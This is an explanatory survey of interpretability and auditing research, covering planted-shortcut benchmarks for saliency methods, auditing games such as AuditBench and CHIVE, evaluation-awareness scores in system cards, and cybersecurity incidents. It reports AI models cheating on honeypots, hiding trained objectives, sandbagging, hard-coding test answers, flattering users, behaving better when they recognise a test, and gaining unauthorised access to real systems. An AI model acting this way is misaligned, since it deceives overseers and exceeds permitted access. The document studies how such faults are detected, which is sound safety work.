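Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted made-up words that determined the label into three collections of text: short film reviews, long film reviews, and online comments labelled for toxicity. The words did this in one of three ways. A single word could be enough, a word could count only when a second word was also present, or the order of two words could matter. A shorter article on the same work, also titled *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022), gives an example of the third way, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie",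 which is labelled 0 because "zeroa" comes first. If only one of the made-up words appears, the review keeps its original label.

Models trained on the mixture of altered and ordinary text correctly labeled at least 99.7% of test examples in which the planted words determined the label, while models trained on the original text alone correctly labeled 50%, which is chance. The first group must therefore have used the planted words.

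Bastings and colleagues then measured precision. For a two-word shortcut, precision is the share of the two highest-ranked words that belong to the shortcut. The table shows results on short reviews for BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes words in sequence. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list of numbers. The "gradient length" is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in the gradient.

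| Method | BERT, single word | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single word | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, with a mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME, with 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Gradient length was the best method for finding shortcuts in BERT and the worst for finding ordered pairs in the LSTM. Success on an easy shortcut was also weak evidence of success on a harder one. On long reviews, gradient times input found the single planted word in the LSTM every time, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the word mattered only if another word was also present.

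Seemingly minor settings had large effects. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient, instead of computing its length, cut precision on single words from 0.99 to about 0.4. For integrated gradients on long reviews, using padding tokens instead of mask tokens as the baseline cut precision from 0.99 to 0.28. Each model was trained only once, so small differences mean little, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

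Bastings and colleagues recommend gradient length for finding simple word cues in BERT, although other researchers had considered it unsuitable because it has no sign. Filippova and Ebert add that developers should repeat the test for shortcuts based on syntax or on overlap between sentences. The experiment was easier than a real audit because every test example contained the shortcut and every model examined used it. The results therefore don't show how often a method would raise a false alarm.

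### Known cues, unknown cues and false alarms

In a 2022 study of images, Adebayo and colleagues added both missing cases: models that ignore the cue and images that don't contain it. They trained networks to judge a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and to recognise ten breeds of dog. In each task they attached one of three cues to a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

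To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they defined a spurious score. They took images without the cue that the network did not assign to the cue's class *j*, added the cue, and counted how often the prediction switched to *j*:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\hat{y}(x+\text{cue}) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big)$$

Suppose a network assigns 200 untagged X-rays to stages of development other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag moves 180 of them to "pre-puberty". Its score is 180/200, or 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a cue, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

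They then compared saliency maps with a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. The comparisons covered three situations:

- **Known cue.** How closely does the spurious network's map of an image with the cue match an ideal map that highlights only the cue? High is good.
- **Unknown cue.** How similar are the spurious and normal networks' maps of images without the cue? High is bad, because an auditor who sees only such images gets no warning.
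- **False alarm.** How similar are the two networks' maps of images with the cue? High is bad, because the normal network ignores it. A stricter version compares the normal network's map with the ideal map of the cue.

For the tag on hand X-rays, the averages were:

| Method | Known cue | Unknown cue | False alarm | False alarm, against the ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
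| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the network did not. Guided Backpropagation had the best score for known cues and the worst for false alarms, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that its scores barely depended on whether a network used the shortcut. On dog photographs, the input gradient's match with the ideal map was 0.71 for the spurious network and 0.76 for the normal one, so the network that ignored the tag appeared to rely on it slightly more.

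The maps failed to reveal blur even when the researchers knew to look for it. On hand X-rays, the known-cue scores fell to between 0.13 and 0.21.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no reliable warning of an unknown cue, but the scores alone don't establish this. For three of the four methods, the unknown-cue score lies in the range they call weak similarity, so the spurious and normal networks did produce different maps. Two normal networks may also produce different maps if they start from different random weights, so a difference helps an auditor only if it looks like a fault.

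The other two kinds of explanation depended just as much on the analyst knowing the cue. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the analyst tested for them, and it was less prone to false alarms than the maps. When the analyst tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores did not differ significantly between spurious and normal networks. Influence functions retrieved more training images containing the cue when the test image also contained it. This worked for all three cues, but the analyst had to choose a test image with the cue and notice what the retrieved images had in common.

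Automatic searches for concepts might remove the need to guess which concepts to test. One such method, ACE, cuts images into segments and tests each kind of segment as a concept. When Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE's segmentation step, the step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. They randomly assigned participants to two groups and warned only one of them about possible spurious cues. Participants saw predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

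| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only TCAV led participants to reject the spurious model, and only when they had been warned. All three explanations helped somewhat even without a warning, lowering the spurious model's rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a developer with a deadline might well release a model that reviewers neither recommend nor reject. With influence functions, every model was rated 3, so they seem to have made people cautious without helping them tell good models from bad.

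Professionals might do better than this group, because only 51 of the 200 participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 were unfamiliar with the subject. Still, earlier studies that Adebayo and colleagues review are not encouraging. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but did little to help them predict its answers on new images. In a large study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), attribution maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

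People also had trouble finding the mistakes of a linear model that predicted house prices, even when they were shown its coefficients (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018). This complicates Rudin's position too, because a person can have a complete and correct account of a model and still miss what is wrong with it.

### Signals that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the maps of a faulty model do contain a warning that people overlook, and that the measures in the 2022 study could not reveal it. To show this, they applied those measures to artificial heatmaps. Ideal heatmaps scored 0.991 on the unknown-cue measure and pure noise scored 0.996, so the measure barely distinguished between them.

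Their own test replaces the human auditor with a classifier. For each planted cue, they train 100 networks that rely on it and 100 that don't. The classifier learns from explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then uses explanations of the remaining 60 networks to predict which ones rely on the cue. Its accuracy on those 60 is the Explainer Divergence Score, and random guessing would score about 0.5. Unlike the similarity measures, this score has the same meaning for heatmaps, concepts and influential training examples.

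Cardozo and colleagues used simple computer-drawn shapes with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the cue. Every type of explanation scored above chance, from 0.57 to 1.00. On three-dimensional shapes, heatmaps from integrated gradients scored at least 0.98. These heatmaps scored equally well on images that lacked the cue and belonged to classes the cue had never marked, where a person would see nothing unusual.

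This is good evidence that the maps contain more information than people can extract from them. But it doesn't show that an auditor can find an unknown cue, because the classifier learned from 140 networks labelled with the correct answer, all involving the same cue as the test. An auditor usually has one network and no labelled examples. Also, the faulty networks were trained on altered images and the sound ones on clean images, so the classifier may have learned to recognise networks trained on images containing the cue, whether or not they relied on it.

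### Bright watermarks and dark watermarks

Separating those two possibilities requires networks that have seen the cue often but gain nothing from it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, included such networks in a study published in February 2026. They added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs in three ways:

- In the confounded data, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark, so it helped to predict the label.
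- In the balanced data, half the dogs and half the cats had it, so it revealed nothing about the label.
- In the third dataset, no image had it.

Networks trained on the confounded data clearly used the shortcut, since their AUC fell from 0.92 on similarly confounded images to 0.79 on balanced ones. Networks trained on balanced data scored about 0.89 on both.

If attribution maps reflected this difference, they should have given the watermark much more importance in the confounded networks. Clark and colleagues measured its importance as

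$$\text{relative importance} = \frac{\text{average attribution inside the watermark's area}}{\text{average attribution over the whole image}}$$

The ratio was about 2 when the image had a watermark and about 1 when it did not, regardless of how the network had been trained. Across five attribution methods, whether the test image had a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced data explained 2% or 3%. The difference between the two training conditions was in the expected direction and statistically significant, but far too small for an auditor to rely on.

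The maps assigned the watermark the most importance in networks trained without watermarks. When these networks were compared with the others, the type of training explained between 3% and 33% of the variation in importance. The maps therefore depended more on whether a network had been trained with the watermark than on whether the watermark was useful to it. This makes the alternative reading of the Explainer Divergence Scores more plausible, although Clark and colleagues did not test those scores.

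They suggest that the maps mostly highlight visually salient features, meaning ones that stand out because they are bright or have sharp edges. To test this, they reversed the images' numerical coding so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones. The pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed essentially the same. But Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermark less importance than its surroundings in all three kinds of network, and integrated gradients did so in two. Methods that multiply a gradient by the pixel's value would be expected to do this.

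A second experiment changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brighter images, regardless of what the network had learned. Only deconvolution, an older gradient-based method, did so mainly in networks for which brightness had been a shortcut.

These results weaken one of the best-known successes of attribution. Clark and colleagues tested LRP with the settings that had revealed the tag in Lapuschkin and colleagues' horse pictures, and they argue that such a tag might have stood out even if the classifier hadn't relied on it. The tag's visual prominence can't be the whole explanation, because the deep network's map of horse pictures highlighted the horse and rider. But the two models were of very different types. The stronger evidence that the classifier relied on the tag is still that removing or adding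 it changed the classifier's output.

The study used only one network design, with default settings, and ignored the sign of the attributions, which might have shown whether the watermark pushed a prediction towards "dog". A network trained on balanced data may also need the watermark's pixels to subtract their brightness from the fur underneath. A map that highlights those pixels would then be faithful without revealing a shortcut. But this can't explain the result for networks that had never seen a watermark. The findings also don't apply directly to Bastings and colleagues' experiments, which used text, because text has no brightness.

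### When to rely on an explanation

Explanations are most reliable for confirming a visible cue that someone already suspects. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing saliency maps on images that contain the cue, for the class the cue predicts. In the hospital case, these are maps of tagged images for the output "sick". Similarly, TCAV has to be run with the cue as the concept and the class it predicts as the output, and influence functions have to be run on a test image that contains the cue.

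A map may highlight a tag that the network ignores, so the highlighting alone doesn't show that the network relies on the tag. The practitioner needs a comparison, such as a second network trained on data in which the tag is equally common in every class. If the maps for both networks highlight the tag, they are not evidence of a shortcut. It also helps to train the same type of model on data with a similar planted cue and check that the chosen method finds it, since a method that works on BERT may fail on an LSTM.

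It is often easier to compute the spurious score directly, by adding the suspected cue to clean images, than to use an explanation. An explanation method such as TCAV, which needs only examples of the cue, is more useful when the cue is hard to add convincingly, as with a patient's age or position.

An explanation that reveals nothing suspicious is usually uninformative. The auditor may have looked at the wrong images. If a tag appears on 2% of the images, a random sample of 20 has about a two in three chance of containing none with the tag. Even with the right images, a saliency map can fail to show a diffuse cue such as blur, and TCAV can't detect a concept that nobody tested.

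A negative result is evidence against a shortcut only if the input contains the suspected cue and the method has found planted cues of the same kind, in the same type of model, nearly every time. Gradient length meets the second condition for BERT on simple word cues in short reviews. If it consistently ranks a suspected word near the bottom in reviews that contain it, the developer has reason to think that BERT is ignoring that word, but not that BERT is free of other shortcuts.

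## Whether tools that read internals help audit language models

An auditor who suspects that an image model relies on a hospital tag can remove the tag from the image and see whether the prediction changes. A language model's shortcut is often harder to isolate, because it can be a general behaviour that scored well in training. Developers train chat models partly with a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The goal is good answers, but training favours whatever the reward model scores highly. If it scores flattering answers slightly too high, the chat model can learn to flatter, and any test based on the same reward model will record the change as an improvement.

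Recognising a test can also be a shortcut, because a model that behaves well only when its situation looks like a test will pass every test it recognises, however it behaves with real users. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests how large this effect can be. It reports a small experiment using a honeypot, a task that offers an easy way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result is tentative because it comes from one task and a couple of days' work.

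A model's activations might represent that it is being tested even if none of its answers mention it. Tools that read internals could then reveal a fault that doesn't show up in ordinary test scores.

### Auditing games

Researchers test whether tools that read internals work through auditing games, in which one group deliberately gives a model a hidden fault and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. The experimenters know the fault, so they can score the auditors' answers, as they can when they plant a shortcut in an image classifier.

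Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way training rewarded it, and then to conceal this objective. Three of the four human teams that audited the model found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. One technique from this exercise is to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal information the model was trained to conceal in its replies.

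Three successes out of four show that auditors can find a concealed fault, but not how much each tool contributed. That requires a measure of uplift, the gain in an auditor's success from having a tool:

$$\text{uplift} = \text{success rate with the tool} - \text{success rate of the same auditor without it}$$

Human teams are badly suited to measuring whether these tools help, because a team that has audited a model once already knows the answer. A reliable estimate would need a new team for every attempt.

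Some auditing games have also shown the limits of relying on behaviour. In Taylor and colleagues (2025), auditors who could only write prompts and read the outputs could not identify sandbagging models, which deliberately do badly on tests of ability.

### Measuring uplift on 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench in February 2026. It replaces the human teams with an AI agent that can start afresh for every run, and it contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Some models flatter every user or invent citations about AI safety. Others favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, or give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

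Each behaviour appears in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two versions learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. All four were then trained not to disclose it, with milder training for one version in each pair and stronger training for the other.

The auditing agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It can always chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it has an additional tool. At the end of a run it lists ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them describes the true behaviour. This standard is generous, because an auditor in real use would have to work out which guess is right. Each overall success rate covers 896 runs, 16 for each model investigated.

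Five configurations add a tool that reads or alters the model's internals. One uses sparse autoencoders. Another uses an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A third uses the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words they would predict if the model stopped there. The other two steer the model, one towards honesty and one towards disclosing its behaviour, by adding a chosen direction to its activations.

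The prompting tools need only the text the model produces. With them, the agent can write the start of the model's answer, or make the model write the user's messages or continue plain text outside a conversation. Each has a manual version, in which the agent writes the prompts, and an automated version, in which another model generates many varied prompts at once. The last tool provides conversations from Petri, a separate program that tests models in risky scenarios.

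| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, automated | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, automated | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer, automated | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, manual | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The effect of the internal tools depended on how the researchers had made the model. The table compares the average success rate of the five tools with that of chat alone.

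| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against disclosure | Average change with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | Milder | +6.7 points (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
| From conversations | Milder | Almost none (both about 34%) |
| From documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| From conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The average for the easiest group slightly understates how well the better tools did, because it includes honesty steering, which scored 11 points below chat alone on that group. The other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and steering towards disclosure did best, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any group.

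The advantage of prompting is also less general than it appears from the overall figures. Automated text continuation succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group and 82.6% on document-trained models with stronger training against disclosure. These models had learned their behaviour from documents, so asking them to continue a document suits them unusually well. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which of these groups most resembles a future model whose fault was not trained in deliberately.

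### Finding evidence and using it

A tool can produce useful evidence of a model's hidden behaviour without helping the agent that audits the model. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They tuned their tools on 12 of the models by quickly checking whether the output was informative about the hidden behaviour, but tools that did well on such checks did not always help the agent.

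One cause is that agents neglect manual text continuation, a useful tool that they never tried in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When agents could write the start of an answer, they often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway. Automation helped because it took these choices away from the agent.

Tools can also distract the agent. Honesty steering often led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Petri changed which faults the agent found more than how many. When models withheld information to protect animals, agents with chat alone found the behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, but agents with Petri found it in only 37. Petri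 raised successes from 17 to 41 of 64 with models that defer to users who are wrong.

Even a relevant clue may not lead to the right hypothesis. One model handles impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected answers to the test cases. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Agents also misread some plain-language evidence, mistaking one model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation for sycophancy even though Petri's summaries described the enthusiasm directly.

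Tools that read internals can help when the agent follows up the clues they provide. One group of models expresses scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On the document-trained version with milder training, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder it found the behaviour in 8 runs, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with either of two automated prompting tools, so internal access was useful here but not necessary.

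People had a similar problem in Adebayo and colleagues' study, where explanations changed their ratings but did not reliably lead them to reject a faulty model. Uplift, or how much a tool improves auditors' results, is therefore a better basis for choosing an auditing tool than whether its output contains the right clue.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Planted faults are convenient because the experimenters know the answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, developed a way to get known answers about natural behaviour. Their system, CHIVE, has four stages:

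1. **Sample.** A target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. **Screen.** A second language model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question that will determine whether any given answer shows the behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new answers each time, and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
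4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the system discards weakly supported ones.

In one case, Google's model Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing a function that picks a random whole number using parameters named "max" and "min". With max set to 10 and min set to 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated this range in 26 of 30 answers, for example as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Gemma had used the names as a shortcut instead of working through the arithmetic, just as a model can use a hospital tag as a shortcut.

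Each experiment tests a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. Karvonen and colleagues count the claim as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it moved by 15 or less. The false claims are plausible because the agent thought those edits were worth trying.

A predictor, such as Claude Opus 4.8, then reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that each claim is true. In some runs it can also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target's activations. The tool's uplift is the difference in AUC between a predictor with the tool and one without it.

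The tools describe activations in different ways. A sparse autoencoder lists up to 15 labeled features that are active at each chosen word or part of a word. An activation oracle answers the predictor's questions about a passage. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in free-form text, without being given a question.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built the natural-language version from two copies of the target model. One copy, *V*, turns an activation *h* into a description *d*. The other, *R*, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone:

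$$d = V(h), \qquad \hat{h} = R(d)$$

Training makes the reconstruction *ĥ* as close as possible to the original activation *h*. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that accurate reconstruction serves as the standard for a good description because nobody knows an activation's true meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in this training directly rewards faithful descriptions, but they report that descriptions become more informative as training proceeds. In an auditing game with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than agents with other methods.

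None of the three tools gave any uplift on natural behaviour. For 1,294 claims about Gemma, the AUCs were:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

Karvonen and colleagues also found no improvement from the tools on a second target model. They varied the number of tool calls and the amount of text the tools could examine, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts for each tool. None of these changes helped, so poor setup is a less likely explanation for the result than it would be after a single failed attempt.

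### Why the readings did not help

The predictors used the tools. With Opus 4.8, the natural-language autoencoder led the predictors to reverse 16% of their predictions for edits that mattered and 10% for edits that didn't. Over 80% of these reversals changed the prediction to "no effect". Accuracy therefore fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on the others, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled.

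In one example, Gemma advised building a chatbot with MiniLM, a model that cannot generate text. Descriptions of Gemma's activations helped the predictor estimate whether a reminder that the chatbot must reply in natural language would change this advice. The descriptions did not mention the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, and the predictor correctly lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

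In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions mentioned famous streamers. The predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference and lowered its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32. In fact, changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

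The descriptions usually included both the feature that the edit would change and the resulting behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. A language model judge checked the descriptions for 479 claims whose edits mattered and found an explicit statement of this kind for only 3 (0.6%). Including the descriptions for every word, not just those at the places the predictor had chosen, raised the figure only to 1.2%.

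Weaker clues were more common, appearing for 47% of the claims whose edits mattered and 30% of those whose edits didn't, so they were somewhat informative. But adding them to a prediction based on the conversation raised its AUC by only 0.001, which suggests that they mostly duplicated information already available from the conversation.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. The trained models became about as accurate as Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation. A different model trained on the same examples did just as well, so the improvement seems to come from learning how the target model usually behaves rather than from an ability to report on its own internals.

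### Planted and natural faults

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted faults are easier to find because narrow training leaves unusual traces. One earlier experiment used a model trained to keep a word secret. An auditor could spot the word by looking for concepts that were active at the start of the model's reply but absent from the conversation.

The cause of a natural behaviour is often already in the conversation. When Gemma misread the random-number function, the code contained the word "max". A tool would probably report that word whether or not it caused the error, along with many other details of the program, but the auditor needs to know which of them caused the error.

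This explanation is plausible, but the tests also involve different tasks. In AuditBench, the agent has to discover the behaviour, whereas in CHIVE, the predictor is given the behaviour and a possible cause, and only has to judge whether the cause is right. A tool might be good for suggesting where to look but poor for deciding between explanations. Testing planted faults in CHIVE's format would show how much of the difference comes from the faults themselves.

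Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tools are most needed for suggesting explanations. They took four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a natural-language autoencoder to explain odd behaviour, such as answering an English prompt in Russian. The cause in that example was faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Karvonen and colleagues gave older Claude models a short description of each behaviour and had them generate five possible causes. In every case, the cause the tool had revealed was among the first three at least 60% of the time. However, they tested only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, so they may have unintentionally included helpful details.

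CHIVE also restricts the tools to reading activations. A predictor that edited the prompt would be running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict, and one that changed the activations would be doing nearly the same. The null result therefore does not apply to steering or to activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from another input.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its published report on tests of the new model, describes a test that altered the model's internals. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in a standard test. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This is more informative than reading the activations alone, because it shows a change in what the model did. But steering can also create faults, as it did in AuditBench,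 where honesty steering produced false admissions, so such a test needs a comparison with other changes of similar size to the activations.

CHIVE keeps only behaviour whose cause can be isolated by editing the prompt, and a full investigation costs about $1.90 in model fees. An auditor with such a case would run the edit and not need a tool that reads internals. These tools would be most valuable where no clean edit exists, such as when deciding whether a model's unspoken awareness of a test affected its choice. Failure on the easier cases makes success on the harder ones less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

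### Internal measures before release

Developers already use tools that read internals to audit language models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural-language autoencoders in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model recognised that it was being tested but did not say so. They checked these findings with other methods.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic's tools revealed features related to concealment and strategic manipulation in the later Mythos Preview. Karvonen and colleagues observe that Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 use such tools on questions whose answers can't be checked independently, such as whether a model was thinking about its grader without saying so. The cards therefore present most of these findings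 with caution.

The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports a score for evaluation awareness, meaning the model's recognition that it is being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews the record of each automated test conversation, and a judge then assigns a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the interpretability readings connect this awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of the conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

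The main objection in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) is that the card gives little indication of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, in what direction or by how much. A model might become more careful when it recognises a test, or it might only mention the possibility in its plans. CHIVE gives a further reason for caution, since a score of 6 depends on a link between an internal state and a choice, and the CHIVE tools almost never revealed such links explicitly. The 43% could still be right, and Anthropic could test it by changing how test-like the situation looks, as in peralice's honeypot, and comparing conversations with high and low scores.

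Interpretability researchers are involved in some decisions about how models are used. Mythos Preview had to pass a new 24-hour period of alignment testing before Anthropic's employees could use it in tools that let it act by itself. A team that included interpretability researchers took part in the testing, according to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the model's card and so a weaker source than the card itself. But there is little evidence that a measurement of a model's internals has delayed or altered a release.

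Model behaviour prompted the clearest change in an official judgement. During 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk, the danger that a model's own misaligned actions cause serious harm, from "very low" to "low". In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the increase to uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Staff found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set that search had missed. They then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

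The rating remained "low" for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating but argues that Anthropic's risk assessments ultimately rest on judgement, with no fixed rule for turning measurements into a rating. If so, a large change in an internal score might not change the rating, and readers of the card cannot tell how large a change would be enough.

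### Whether internal evidence can persuade

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that this will remain the normal pattern. In its example, a very good method for reading a model's honest predictions indicates that an action would have terrible consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but people can't see how the action would cause them, even after an explanation. The essay predicts that decision-makers would not withdraw a valuable model on this basis, however strong the technical support for the method. It argues that convincing evidence would have to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

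The essay makes an exception for internal evidence that is supported by behaviour. If researchers could read malicious reasoning in a model's activations, and that reasoning predicted what the model did, the two together might be enough. Internal tools can also help auditors find an input on which the model does something plainly unacceptable. Auditors must limit this search, because with enough effort they might make any model look misaligned. Once a model has behaved badly, such as by sabotaging a piece of research, internal evidence can help show whether it did so deliberately.

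This is a prediction about people and institutions, so it could be true even if the tools were excellent. Anthropic's change of rating fits the prediction, but one case is weak evidence. A reader of the essay replied that interpretability researchers should treat the prediction as a challenge to explain their findings better. Clearer explanations would help if decision-makers doubted a reliable tool only because they did not understand it, but not in the xqc case, where the description was readable and pointed to the wrong conclusion.

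Evidence from a model's internals can influence decisions even if it doesn't persuade everyone. Redwood Research suggests that staff who trust a detector could tighten the precautions around a suspect model, or use the detector to compare ways of preventing misalignment. (Training a model directly against a detector raises separate problems.) A company could also commit in advance, perhaps by contract, to act when a measure crosses a threshold. It would then need to know how often the measure flags a sound model and how often it misses a fault. Tests with planted faults can provide such estimates, but an estimate from one kind of model could be badly wrong for another. In AuditBench, the internal tools went from helping to hurting when only the training against disclosure changed.

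## Whether interpretability scores predict performance on new data

A developer who uses an interpretability score to choose between models assumes that the model with the better score will also do better on new data. The scores must therefore rank the models in roughly the right order before the new data arrives. An audit needs a weaker assumption, because it succeeds if it finds one real fault. Researchers have tested the developer's assumption by scoring many models and then measuring their performance on out-of-distribution data. Agreement with human experts has mostly failed to predict this performance, but some measures of a model's internal structure have predicted it fairly well.

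### Overlap with an expert's region

Viviano and colleagues initially believed that a network whose saliency maps highlight the right anatomy is likely to generalise, but their results led them to doubt it. They built three tasks in which a shortcut predicted the correct label during training but the wrong one in the test. Each task had masks marking the relevant part of the image. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, in the standard way and with five methods that use the masks to discourage reliance on the rest of the image. They ran each method ten times.

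In the synthetic task, the network had to tell whether a picture contained one cross or two. During training, a small box always appeared in the lower right corner of pictures with two crosses and the lower left corner of pictures with one. The test pictures reversed this, so a network that relied on the box would get every answer wrong and score an AUC of 0, as networks with standard training did. All five mask-based methods did better, and networks whose maps overlapped more with the masks tended to have a higher AUC. Even here the link was imperfect, since networks trained on pictures with scrambled backgrounds generalised well although their maps still highlighted the box.

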